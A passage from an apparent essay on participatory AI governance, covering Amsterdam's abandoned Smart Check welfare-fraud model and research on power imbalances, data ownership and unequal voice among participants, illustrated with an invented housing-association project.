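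Amsterdam began to design Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers were deciding which applications to send for investigation, and more than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing, while applicants might wait for money they needed. The city wanted fewer, better-chosen investigations, and in one document projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Because the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents when it used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, Amsterdam's team chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace. The team trained it on the outcomes of 3,400 earlier investigations.

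In late 2021, the team presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the presentation covered the algorithm's purpose, its data and variables, and the analysis of bias. Two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, for three reasons:

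- Variables such as year of birth built discrimination into the algorithm.
- The city would be processing a great deal of personal data to catch a small share of irregular applications, which the council called "disproportionate". By its estimate, only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

On the council's advice, the team removed age and other variables that might introduce bias and cut the total number of variables. It kept working on the model even though the council had also advised abandoning it. After six months the council had ended its involvement. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all gave their approval.

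In May 2022, the team's first test showed that the model wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of people of Western nationality. The team also tested the human caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The team then reweighted the training examples until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. In the pilot, which the city says ran from April to August 2023, Smart Check assessed nearly 1,600 real applications while a person reviewed the same ones.

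The two accounts of the results differ. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives (people flagged without good reason), but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The reporters found that the model flagged more applicants, although it was meant to flag fewer, and that it was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a check. It had also become more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

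These accounts are hard to reconcile. A model that flags more people, and fewer of them wrongly, must be flagging more people correctly, but the reporters found no such improvement. The reporters' account deserves more weight because they had the model and data from real applications, while the city's summary gives no figures. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Algorithm Register makes confident claims about fairness and accuracy, but it describes the pilot as still under way, so it can't show which account is right.

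According to both accounts, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of meeting its condition on preventing unintended discrimination. This worked as a stop condition, although the caseworkers would not have met a standard of certainty either. Some of the team wanted to continue testing, perhaps for another 12 months. The city council endorsed his decision the following April. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

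The Participation Council, which the city discontinued in 2024, had asked for this outcome 20 months earlier. Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in developing the algorithm, which is fair with regard to the variables. The council had also warned of discrimination, the risk that eventually ended the project. But it was the alderman who decided to stop, after a pilot that the council had opposed.

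Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thinks there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system and that its members feared another scandal. If he is right, the city should have asked the council about the tool's purpose in 2019 instead of presenting a developed plan two years later. But opponents who cannot be persuaded may still have good reasons. One accurate warning doesn't show that the council's judgement was reliable, however, because a group that rejects every algorithm would give accurate warnings about the bad ones too.

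Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that stopping was "a decision to go back to the analog process", which the city's own test had shown to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, agreed that the old process discriminated and replied that the council had always said so. The council's objection to the old process had even less effect. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

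An agency can avoid this by pairing any stop condition with a promise about how it will improve the process that remains. Amsterdam had many suggestions. City councillor Elisabeth IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser who recommended ending the project, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

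### How organisations come to stop

Smart Check ended before full deployment, which is unusual among publicly reported cases. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 in which an organisation had abandoned the system. Organisations abandoned 77 of these systems (85%) after deployment, about 5% as proposals and another 5% as pilots. The repository mostly contains news about systems in use, so a tool that an organisation quietly dropped after a difficult meeting would seldom appear in it.

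Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 practitioners to find less publicized cases. The practitioners described 12 abandoned systems, most of which ended before launch. They also described five systems that they thought should have been abandoned but were not. One was a tool for extracting details from leases. The practitioner who described it had warned that it might invent facts, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Few of those surveyed had a formal process for deciding whether to build a system.

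Feedback from affected people and other outsiders contributed to about half of the 91 public cases (Chappidi and Singh give 48 in their text and 45 in a table). Much of it was public backlash, criticism from advocacy groups or investigative reporting, which the organisation had not asked for. In the survey, such feedback mattered for 8 of the 17 systems, technical and data problems for 14, shortages of money or skills for 9, and ethical concerns for only 3. The survey is very small, but it suggests that tenants who oppose a ranking should ask about its running costs and error rate as well as its fairness.

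Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had succeeded in at least one place. They chose well-documented cases, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. Here too, most of the abandoned systems had already been deployed, and in most cases the owner chose to drop them. Courts forced some owners to stop, but the process was slow. In Idaho, where an algorithm had cut people's home care, their lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts.

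Early notice helped the critics. Before using an algorithm to allocate home care, Missouri authorities made their plan public. Legal aid groups, researchers and nurses then estimated the algorithm's effect on 1,200 patients. Some owners who gave such notice dropped their systems before anyone was harmed. By contrast, Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public learned of it.

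Owners found it much harder to give up an algorithm once other work depended on it. When courts struck down systems that assessed people for benefits, officials had to train human assessors quickly. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend that owners plan and budget for a fallback from the beginning. For the housing association, this could be as simple as having call handlers keep entering their own urgency codes during the pilot, so that the old system is ready if the board stops the ranking.

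Abandoned systems also come back. After some cities dropped the predictive policing company PredPol, it changed its name and kept selling elsewhere. Several practitioners told Chappidi and Singh that their organisations would probably return to a project once they had more time or staff. The record of a decision to stop should therefore include what would have to change before anyone reopens it, and who must be asked. The housing association, for example, has three years left on its licence, and the supplier will probably offer the ranking again next spring.

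### Whether a small group may stop a public project

A common objection to giving participants this much power is that they have no mandate. The Participation Council had 15 members, while about 35,000 people in Amsterdam were receiving welfare by the end of 2024 and many more were paying for it. A small group can be unrepresentative, and if it blocks a good system, people outside the group also lose out.

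Birhane and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that participation run by private actors or parallel institutions cannot replace democratic politics, and that decisions involving the coercive enforcement of law need stronger legitimacy. They also point out that invitations tend to miss the worst-off people, including those with little time or low literacy. Investigating welfare fraud is close to coercive enforcement, so on this view giving the Participation Council a veto would have been a mistake.

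But the objection also applies to the project team. Amsterdam's elected councillors heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, a year after the Participation Council had asked the city to stop, and officials had carried on in the meantime without their vote. IJmker felt that the councillors were "being informed" rather than asked for a decision. An advisory group that lacks the mandate to end a project can still have the right to pause it until an elected body votes. Under such a rule, Amsterdam's councillors would have debated Smart Check in the spring of 2022, before the first test of the model, and might well have voted to let it continue.

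A stop condition that the elected body adopts in advance largely avoids this objection, because whoever applies the condition is carrying out that body's decision. The objection is also weak against a veto in a project such as Masakhane, where the people who say no are refusing to continue their own work.

A wider vote is another way to gain a mandate. In the invented project, the eight tenants on the planning group could be allowed to pause the order for two months and call a ballot of every household on Millbrook. The board would still decide, but to go against the result it would have to overrule a vote of the whole estate rather than the views of eight people. Ballots suit questions of preference, such as whether tenants would rather have the ranking or the plumbers, but they are a poor way to settle questions of rights, because a majority may be content with a system that harms a few.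 Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of Indian respondents supported facial recognition to identify protesters. If one disabled tenant shows that the ranking would regularly put her requests last, the association should check whether she is right, however her neighbours vote.

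## Power between the project team and participants

In question 4, Birhane and colleagues ask what a team will do to "manage and mitigate the effects of the power imbalance" between itself and the participants. The wording implies that the imbalance will remain, so a team could answer by only making meetings more pleasant. A more useful answer starts by listing each of the team's advantages. The team sets the agenda, chooses whom to invite, understands the technology, holds the money, and is paid to attend meetings during working hours. It usually owns the results. Sometimes it also controls something participants need, such as a job, a benefit, a home or medical care.

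Each advantage needs its own countermeasure, and some countermeasures give participants much more influence than others. The last column of the decision list names the person who can change each decision. A measure gives participants influence over a decision if it puts them in that column or lets them hold up the person named there. Other measures only make meetings more comfortable. They can still be worth the money, since a tenant who can't find childcare can't vote either, but a team should not describe them as sharing power.

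### The agenda

Sharvari Bondre, in an essay on participation in AI, describes research on job placement in Danish municipalities. The data scientists began with the idea of building algorithms to profile individuals, while the caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions in the organisation. A workshop on fair profiling would have given the caseworkers no opportunity to raise that problem.

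An independent facilitator helps a little, because they can stop the engineers from talking too long and ask quiet participants what they think. The team has to pay a fee and give up some control over the meeting. If the team hires the facilitator to work through its own topics, the meeting becomes more polite without covering anything different. Participants should be able to choose the facilitator and add their own topics.

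Votes give participants more power, if they hold enough seats. Two tenants on a committee of nine can lose every vote and still be recorded in the minutes as having taken part. If participants and the team have equal numbers, participants can block the team's plan and make the team negotiate only if a tied vote puts the plan on hold. Holding the plan causes delay, and managers have to give up some control over an outcome for which they remain responsible.

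The seats also have to exist early. Gautam argues that people should set up accountability structures together before anyone develops or deploys the technology.

### The guest list

Kim and colleagues drew the 37 projects in their recruitment study from earlier reviews, recent conferences and literature searches, and stopped adding projects when they no longer found new kinds of recruitment. Two of the researchers coded each project for who was recruited, who did the recruiting and how. The team also contacted ten researchers with experience of participatory AI and interviewed five of them for an hour each.

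The projects most often recruited the system's users (24 of 37) and people who create or label data (23). Only 14 recruited people the system would make decisions about. A project could appear in more than one group. In the housing example, the users are the call handlers, so a team that invited only them could truthfully say it had involved users.

Teams often had practical reasons for leaving people out. One team building a tool for healthcare workers did not recruit patients because they were harder to engage and less directly connected to the tool. One interviewee left out a group because including it might have added years of approvals and other logistics. The interviewee later regretted this, thinking that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. Inviting stand-ins, such as housing officers in place of tenants, is easier, but the team then doesn't hear from the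 people whose views it needed.

Of the 37 projects, 22 recruited through organisations, 17 through channels such as advertisements and social media, 10 through personal networks and 6 at events. All five interviewees relied heavily on people they already knew. One acknowledged that this means "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Finding new people is slow, and another interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local nonprofits without getting a single collaboration.

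Kim and colleagues list who initiated recruitment in each project and which projects let participants "own" the process. Comparing the lists suggests that the two may be linked. Participants owned the process in 3 of the 5 projects where they had initiated recruitment, but in only 5 of the 24 where researchers had. The comparison is limited because the first group has only five projects, two of which are also in the second. A community organised enough to start a project may also be better at keeping control of it, regardless of who initiates recruitment.

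Meg Young (2025), in *Participatory AI? Begin with the Most Affected People*, argues for prioritizing the people a system is most likely to harm. A random sample of the public is more representative, but it can dilute their concerns with the opinions of people who have little at stake. In a random sample of the housing association's tenants, most people would probably have a working boiler.

The obvious remedy is to let a community organisation choose some of the participants. This takes a few weeks, and the team will no longer know everyone taking part. It changes what the team hears, but the same people still make the decision unless the new participants also get votes.

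### Technical knowledge and time

Participants normally learn about the technology from the people who want to build it. The Scandinavian projects of the 1970s and 80s addressed this through what Birhane and colleagues call the Collective Resource Approach, in which researchers shared knowledge about new technologies with workers and helped their unions negotiate with employers. The knowledge therefore strengthened organisations already on the workers' side.

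An adviser whom participants choose and the project pays does the same on a small scale. An adviser chosen by the tenants can say that the supplier's figures are wrong, whereas one hired by the team will tend to explain them. The team also has to give the adviser the specification and the test results, and the supplier may object. The adviser has no vote, but a board that has to record its reasons will find it harder to dismiss a well-argued technical objection than a tenant's general unease.

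Project staff also have more time than participants, which is a less obvious advantage. They read the papers at work, while participants read them in their own time, often after putting their children to bed. Paying for reading time, sending papers two weeks ahead and publishing clear notes all help participants keep up. Of the usual measures, though, only a rule that nobody may finalise a decision until participants have had the papers for an agreed period affects the decisions themselves. Such a rule will sometimes make the project miss a deadline.

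### Money, including payment

A team that controls the budget can pay for the tests it likes and call the others too expensive. Giving participants part of the budget changes this if they can spend it without the team's approval. The team then has to accept that they might commission a survey it considers pointless, and that the survey might turn out to be pointless.

Paying participants does not give them control over the project, but they are still owed payment for their time. If the engineer, the facilitator and the researcher all earn money from a meeting, the participants whose knowledge they came for should too. Unpaid participation also favours people who can afford to work for free. One researcher interviewed by Kim and colleagues said that community organisations and their staff also need to be paid, including for coordination. Kim and colleagues gave each of their own interviewees,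 four academics and one person from a nonprofit, a $50 gift card for an hour's conversation. A project team could consider that amount when deciding what to offer residents.

Paying people for work does not always make it participation. Bondre criticises organisations that describe data labelling and content moderation as community engagement when the workers, often in the Global South, are underpaid.

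High payment, on the other hand, can be an "undue inducement", the research ethics term for an offer so attractive that people accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. Someone who can't pay the heating bill would find it hard to turn down £500 for a copy of their medical records. Regular payments can also make people reluctant to criticise whoever pays them.

Paying poor people less to protect them is hard to defend, because they face the same risk for less money. It is better to reduce the risk and make sure payment does not depend on agreement. A team can pay everyone the same hourly rate, pay people for attending whatever they say, and keep payment for time separate from any request for data. It should also pay for the agreed hours if participants persuade it to cancel the project.

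In the invented housing project, a tenant earns £180 for attending the three planning meetings, which is unlikely to stop anyone from objecting. A longer role with 60 paid hours would pay £1,200. If that role ended when the association dropped the ranking model, a tenant who had worked 20 hours would lose £800 by persuading the association to drop it. The association could remove this conflict of interest by promising that she can work the remaining hours overseeing whatever replaces the model.

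### Masakhane, where participants were the team

Masakhane, the network for African-language translation, avoided several of these advantages by not having a separate project team. Its members described their work in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020). In 2018, only five of the 2,695 affiliations at five major language technology conferences were African institutions, so researchers elsewhere made most of the decisions about whether and how computers would handle African languages.

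Building a translation system takes people to write texts, translate them, select them for a dataset, train the model and evaluate its output. In a crowdsourcing project, speakers of the language only supply the data. Masakhane set no entry requirements and assigned no fixed roles. Someone who joined because they wanted teaching material in their own language could follow the tutorials, find a mentor and end up training models. Members voted on the agendas of the public meetings and reading groups. They also shared the notes openly so that people who missed a week could still follow the work.

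More than 400 people from at least 20 countries joined within a year. They published 46 benchmarks (trained models with test results that others can try to beat) for translation from English into 39 African languages and for a few other language combinations. The 33 members who contributed benchmarks chose the languages that mattered to them.

Letting speakers evaluate the models exposed a weakness that tests on religious texts had missed. Most of the models had learned from such texts. On similar texts, the model for Dendi, a West African language, scored 22 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference version on a scale from 0 to 100. Its translation of a COVID-19 survey scored only 0.3 when compared with a speaker's corrected version. Eleven volunteers evaluated 707 translations in ten days, often with help from family or friends.

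Nekoto and colleagues present the project as an experiment, but it had no comparison group, and they judged it largely by the number of participants and what those participants produced. In a voluntary survey, 86.5% of respondents said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators, but people who had stopped participating were probably less likely to answer. Still, the project probably could not have attracted its range of languages and contributors without the open roles.

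Some advantages remained outside the network. Members trained models on Google's computing service, and the evaluators were unpaid. Anyone could download the results for free. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with more data and computing power could build products from them without supporting the speakers, and so become "the legitimate arbiters of African languages". That would be co-optation, even though the project had treated everyone inside it as an equal. Birhane and colleagues describe this as a risk and report no case of it.

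According to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), Masakhane's language hub is now collecting data in 50 languages and aims for 500 hours of speech in each. The Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab have joined it in a project that provides money and cloud computing. This support may give members the resources they lacked in 2020, but it also gives the funders a say in which work gets done, even if members vote on meeting agendas.

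### Who owns the results

A written agreement on ownership can reduce the risk of co-optation, and African language projects have tried several versions. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Esethu Framework* that ordinary open licences wrongly assume everyone who can download a dataset is equally able to use it. They mention an earlier project that translated more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect spoken in Namibia, but did not release them because no suitable licence would have benefited the people who created them.

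Their own licence allows research and lets African companies use the data commercially. Other companies must pay, and the money must fund more data in the same language, which provides fairly paid work for speakers. The first dataset under the licence contains recordings of eight isiXhosa speakers.

Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand a dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20% a quarter. Over twelve months that adds up to about 16% of the original cost, enough for fewer than two extra hours at the original price. Reaching 893 hours would take several hundred times as much income, or far cheaper recording. The licence sets out who should benefit, but it is much less clear how much there will be to share.

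Other projects have chosen differently. *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African terminology, uses a licence called NOODL that also requires benefit-sharing. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026) requires companies to ask for approval case by case, which is a stronger right than a fee because the project can refuse. *Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech dataset, uses a standard open licence for the sake of openness and acknowledges the licence's shortcomings. Māori speakers in New Zealand, who recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days, were the most restrictive and kept the data from companies altogether.

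All of these agreements shift decisions to the community, but a licence only helps if somebody notices a breach and can afford to act on it. Keeping the data private is easier to enforce, but the community gives up whatever outsiders might have built with the data or paid for it.

For a smaller project, the agreement can be two pages. It should say who owns the data and the model, whether the supplier may reuse them for other customers, whose names go on a publication, and what happens if somebody sells the product. Participants should be free to publish their own account. Giving them a veto over the team's publications is riskier, since they could use it to suppress an unwelcome finding. Letting them add a dissent to the team's report protects them without that risk. The parties will need a lawyer for a day or two, and the supplier may raise its price.

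### Whether participation needs legal teeth

A team that adopts every measure described so far could still abandon them at any time. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, consider this the central problem. They argue that participation lacks "teeth" as long as developers can exclude people or ignore their input at will.

This argument relies on the idea of domination in political philosophy. A benevolent dictator may treat people well for years, but they have no guarantee that this will continue and no way to insist on it. Participants are in a similar but milder position when a team adopts their suggestions out of goodwill. A long list of adopted suggestions therefore does not prove that participants had power. Better evidence comes from what happened when they wanted something the team did not.

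European law currently offers little help. Maas and Moreno Inglés note that the EU's AI Act refers to involving stakeholders "when relevant" and says that organisations using high-risk systems "could" involve them. They propose that the law require an independent party, trained in including stakeholders, to take part in the design process. Developers would have to disclose what participants told them and what they did with it, and participants could contest the result. An essay in Tech Policy Press similarly calls for legally binding participatory audits.

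Maas and Moreno Inglés suggest that the independent party could both advise the team on whom to include and check whether the team included people properly. This weakens the proposal because the party would be judging its own advice. They also do not settle who would pay the party, which would not be very independent if it relied on the developer for its next contract.

They also want to change ownership, for instance through cooperatives in which workers or users own a digital platform. This would address advantages that meetings cannot change, but they acknowledge that working out how to achieve it needs much more work. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) also calls for collective ownership of data. It distinguishes rights to have an AI system's decision explained or to contest it from a "power right" to shape the system's goals and data. A complaints process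 offers participants only the first kind of right, while a voting seat offers the second.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has objected that participation is expensive and slow and may lead to worse decisions. As Maas and Moreno Inglés describe his argument, coercion or pervasive effects on people's lives could justify it despite these drawbacks, but AI adds neither to what institutions already do. They reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI. That argument is very broad, since people can't opt out of electricity either. The case for giving a housing association's tenants a say can be narrower. The association can evict them, and they can't take their repairs to a competitor, so the case rests on power that the landlord already held before using AI.

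One argument against requiring legal rights is that informal practice already changes outcomes. Masakhane's members voted on the agenda without a legal right to do so. The researchers interviewed by Kim and colleagues thought that results depended mainly on relationships. One nonprofit did not use its algorithm in daily work but still benefited because the research helped with administrative tasks. Other partners gained funding or standing with governments. A researcher who hopes to work in the same neighbourhood for ten years also has a good reason to keep promises that are not legally enforceable.

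This evidence gives only the researchers' side, since Kim and colleagues interviewed no community groups. It also shows that such relationships are fragile. Three of the five interviewees said that algorithms they had made for nonprofits were no longer in use, in some cases because the researchers had moved to another university. A written right stays in force after a friendly researcher leaves. But official status is not enough by itself. Amsterdam's Participation Council was an official advisory body, and the city continued with Smart Check against its advice.

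Informal practice probably works best where both sides can leave. A Masakhane volunteer who disliked the agenda could stop contributing, and the project would lose a translator. Where participants cannot leave, they have less to bargain with and need firmer rights.

### When the landlord runs the process

Tenants on Millbrook, the estate in the invented project, can't easily leave. The association that invites them to criticise its software also decides about rent arrears, transfers and evictions. It may never have punished anyone for speaking up, but tenants don't know that, and a few will have heard that a neighbour was punished. The engagement officer can't reassure them, because she has no authority over the tenancy team.

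The board therefore has to provide protection that does not depend on the association's goodwill. For example, the board could agree in writing that staff who deal with tenancies will not attend the meetings or see who said what. For two years, any action against a participant's tenancy would first go to a caseworker at a local law centre, who could suspend it for 28 days and inspect the file. A tenant with real arrears would still have to pay them, but the association would need to show that the case did not begin with something she said in a meeting.

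With that in place, the board could give a panel of three tenants and three staff members four of the decisions on the list: the target variable, the exclusion rules, the labels and the metric. If the panel tied, the step would wait two weeks and then go to the board, which would have to give its reasons in public. The tenants could first vote secretly among themselves and then cast their three votes as a block, so that no tenant has to oppose the head of repairs alone.

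The full set of measures might cost this much, with all figures invented:

| The landlord's advantage | Measure | Cost | Does it move decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Facilitator chosen by the tenants' association for three meetings | £1,500 | No |
| Agenda | Three of six votes on the panel, with 60 paid hours for each tenant | £3,600, and up to two weeks per tie | Yes, on four rows |
| Guest list | The tenants' association fills half the places | £600 for letters and calls | No |
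| Technical knowledge | Adviser chosen by the tenants' association | £3,000 | Indirectly |
| Money | Budget that the tenants spend without approval | £10,000 | Yes, up to that sum |
| Time | Pay, childcare and interpreters for the planning meetings | £2,040 | No |
| Ownership | Agreement on reuse of the data and on publication | £2,000 for a lawyer | Yes, on later use |
| Control of the home | Caseworker outside the association | £1,500 | Only by delaying reprisals |

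The total is £24,240, or about 16% of the grant. The board had already planned for the adviser and the planning meetings, so the new spending is £19,200. More than half of that is the tenants' own budget, which would cover, for instance, the £9,000 needed to re-code 1,000 old repair requests. The tenants could go ahead with this even if the head of repairs thought it a waste of money.

An association that can't afford everything should start with the caseworker, because votes mean little if the voters are afraid, and £1,500 is small compared with the price of the software. The panel should come next. A facilitator is the easiest item to persuade a board to fund because it threatens nobody, which is also why it should not be the only one.

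Some signs of failure would appear within months. Tenants might discuss the wording of the reporting form at length and never mention evictions, while sharper criticism arrives in unsigned notes. The caseworker might receive no complaints, which could mean that all is well or that nobody trusts the arrangement. A few private conversations held by the tenants' association would help to show which. The panel's minutes are easier to interpret. If they show that the tenants have never won a vote against the head of repairs, the board should ask the tenants why before it renews the panel for another year.

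## Power differences among participants

A measure that gives participants more power in relation to the project team can also give some participants power over others. On the hypothetical panel, three tenants vote secretly among themselves and then cast all three votes as a bloc, so that nobody has to oppose the head of repairs alone. But if two of the tenants agree, they also decide the third tenant's vote, against her wishes.

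In question 5, Birhane and colleagues ask what a team will do about "the power differential within the participant group(s)". The community in a project plan may include managers and the people they supervise, established leaders and newcomers, men and women, fluent speakers and people who need an interpreter. Mushkani and colleagues list fair representation of such mixed communities among the practical hurdles that participatory AI often faces. If a team ignores these differences, the people who already have the most influence in the community will usually have the most influence on the project.

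People can lose influence because they never attend, because they attend but hardly speak, or because they speak but the group then decides in a way that leaves them out. Each problem needs a different remedy. Providing an interpreter doesn't help a tenant who was never invited, and a group that shares speaking time equally can still use a voting rule under which the same eight people always lose.

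### Who is in the room

Development agencies have far more experience than AI teams of running participation among people with unequal power. In 2012, Mansuri and Rao's *Localizing Development* reviewed almost 500 studies of participatory development and decentralisation for the World Bank. It focused on participation set up by governments and donors, and left out movements that people start themselves.

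One of the main concerns is elite capture, in which the better-off or better-connected members of a community take over a process meant for everyone, or take most of its benefits. On balance, people who took part in civic activities were wealthier, better educated, of higher social status, more often male and better connected politically than those who did not. This may partly be because a poor person gives up more to spend an evening at a meeting. The poor also often benefited less, since projects typically allocated resources in line with what elite groups wanted. Capture tended to be worse in places that were remote, poor or less literate, or that had large disparities of caste, race or gender.

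Project design could make power differences among participants worse. Large sums of money attracted better-off people. Competitive applications could exclude the weakest communities, and so could requiring them to pay part of the cost, which funders had long treated as proof of commitment. A housing association would risk excluding its weakest estates if it offered its workshop to whichever estate sent in the best application.

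Capture is also easy to miss. According to Mansuri and Rao, communities tend to be more satisfied with decisions they took part in, even when their participation did not change the decision. They also often tell facilitators what they think the facilitators want to hear. High marks on a feedback form are therefore weak evidence that a workshop was fair.

The review found that community involvement modestly improved the quality of infrastructure and that careful design with close oversight seemed to limit capture, so it is not a case against participation. Most of the evidence comes from villages and donor projects, and the size of the effects may not carry over to a software workshop. The underlying cause probably still applies, because a tenant with two jobs would also have less time for meetings about software.

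Reserved seats are the usual remedy for power differences among participants. Mansuri and Rao found almost no evaluations of reserved places in community-driven projects, but found broadly positive evidence from Indian village councils. Quotas in those councils tended to shift politicians' incentives towards the group that held the seats, and women who had held a reserved seat were more likely to run for an open one later. Lasting change took time, so an AI project that runs for a few months can't expect it.

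Reserved seats can miss important divisions because the organisers choose the categories. The housing association could reserve places for women, older tenants and disabled tenants, and fill all of them with people from the renovated blocks. The person in the disabled tenant's seat may also have to speak for neighbours whose needs she doesn't know. Asking tenants what divides the estate before naming any seats would be better. Tenants on Millbrook might name the condition of their block, which would not appear on a standard equality form.

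### Who speaks

In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) tested whether adding women to a group is enough to give them an equal voice. They put 470 people into 94 groups of five, randomly assigning each group's number of women, from zero to five, and whether it would decide by majority or unanimously. Each group had to agree on a principle for sharing money that its members would earn later in the experiment. Discussions averaged about 25 minutes, and the researchers used a separate audio track for each person to measure how long they spoke.

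If everyone spoke equally, each person would take 20% of the time. The mixed groups came out like this:

| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

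Under majority rule, a woman alone with four men spoke for much less than her share of the time, and women reached an equal share only when there were four of them. Requiring unanimity nearly closed the gap for the lone woman, probably because the men could not finish without her agreement. But it helped the lone man just as much, and he took 29% of the speaking time. A rule that protects whoever is in the minority will also protect a minority that doesn't need it, such as one manager among four workers.

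Speaking time matters because people who talked more also got more votes as the most influential member of their group. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant's *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* also found that when women were few and the group decided by majority rule, the interruptions women received were negative on balance, and both the women and others saw them as less influential.

The 2012 experiment has limits. Each figure in the table comes from only six to ten groups, and the result for three women under majority rule did not match the researchers' prediction. All the participants were white and non-Hispanic. The groups also met only once, so tenants who have been neighbours for 20 years may behave differently.

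Longer contact does not remove the problem. *Strength in Numbers?* (Karpowitz, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023) reports two field experiments with 1,241 American students, whose teams worked together for four months. After a joint task, each student named the most influential team member. On a scale where 1 means women got votes in proportion to their numbers, women in mostly male teams scored about 0.35 lower than women in mostly female teams. They were also less likely to become the team's spokesperson, even though the team could win money by picking the best one.

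In the second experiment, the researchers randomly appointed a man or a woman to lead each team halfway through the term, in a purely administrative role. Women's influence rose substantially under a female leader, even in mostly male teams, while students' answers to questions about sexist attitudes stayed the same. This may encourage a team running a workshop, since it can choose who chairs a meeting but is unlikely to change anyone's beliefs in a short time.

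Most of this evidence is about gender, but one study also offers evidence about language. *Effects of team diversity on individual performance and voice* (Contreras Silva, Orsini and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned postgraduates to small teams for three months of research work. Non-native English speakers felt more heard in teams with a larger share of women. Feeling heard may differ from influencing the work, but the result suggests that one kind of difference among participants can affect another, which a team could miss if it counts only the interpreters it has hired.

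None of these experiments tested rotating turns, in which everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice. Rotating turns are an easy way to stop two people from filling an hour, but they give the same two minutes to a tenant with a collapsing ceiling and a tenant with no complaints. They can also embarrass someone who is still looking for the words, and later speakers may just agree with the first. Letting people pass and starting with a different person each time reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

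Anonymous input, such as cards that people fill in before the discussion, helps those who fear a neighbour or a boss. But it suits people who write easily, and nobody can ask the writer of a card what she meant. In a small group, the details may reveal who wrote it. Anonymity can also hide who would suffer, because readers can't tell which cards came from people in damp flats. A secret vote at the end of a meeting is not enough either, since women in the 2012 experiment still spoke less even though their groups voted by secret ballot.

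### Separate sessions before joint ones

In that experiment, women in all-women groups talked for longer than women in groups where they were the majority, which is some support for letting people meet on their own first. *AI From the Margins (AIM)*, the Dutch healthcare project, did this with residents and policy workers. The 13 residents met three times in two groups without the policy workers. Two or three policy workers then joined each group for the fourth session, but the residents could still call the conversation off. Afterwards, the residents again reflected on their own before everyone reflected together.

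The researchers had planned to draft policy guidelines, but the residents soon turned the discussion to why healthcare was failing people like them. The residents recorded the officials' answers and asked for contact details. One resident remarked that "the people responsible for this do not dare to come here". Some officials were frustrated by how little the residents knew about AI, and the groups produced no guidelines.

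A manager who wanted guidelines would call that a failure, but it could equally be a sign that the separate sessions worked, because people who feel weak in a meeting rarely take over its agenda. The project's results don't show which reading is right, since no comparison group met the officials from the start. The project also did not involve workers and their own managers, a setting where the workers could lose their jobs.

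The housing association has such a case among its own staff. The model would learn from the urgency codes that call handlers typed, and some of them may have exaggerated a code to get a plumber sent out. Those who did would be unwise to admit it in front of their supervisor. In a separate session, the call handlers could explain how often it happens, and one person could take a summary without names to the joint meeting.

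Separate sessions take extra evenings, and people who prepare apart may arrive with fixed positions and treat any concession as a betrayal. Mansuri and Rao found that people tend to form groups with others like themselves, so participatory projects rarely bring different groups together and may reinforce the divisions between them. The organisers also decide who belongs in which group, and each group still has its own confident speakers. A separate session should therefore end with a short list of points and questions, and members should put off voting until they have heard from the other groups.

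### WeBuildAI and the weight of a vote

WeBuildAI, a 2019 research project, handled disagreement by giving each participant a computer model that voted on their behalf. The project took place at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff matched every donation to a recipient by hand, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

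Over a year, the researchers worked with three members of staff, eight recipient organisations, six volunteer drivers and six donors. The process had four steps:

1. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in distance, local poverty, size and so on. A program learned from their answers how much each factor mattered to them. They also wrote their own scoring rules and then chose whichever version represented them better.
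2. For each new donation, every participant's model ranked all the organisations that could take it.
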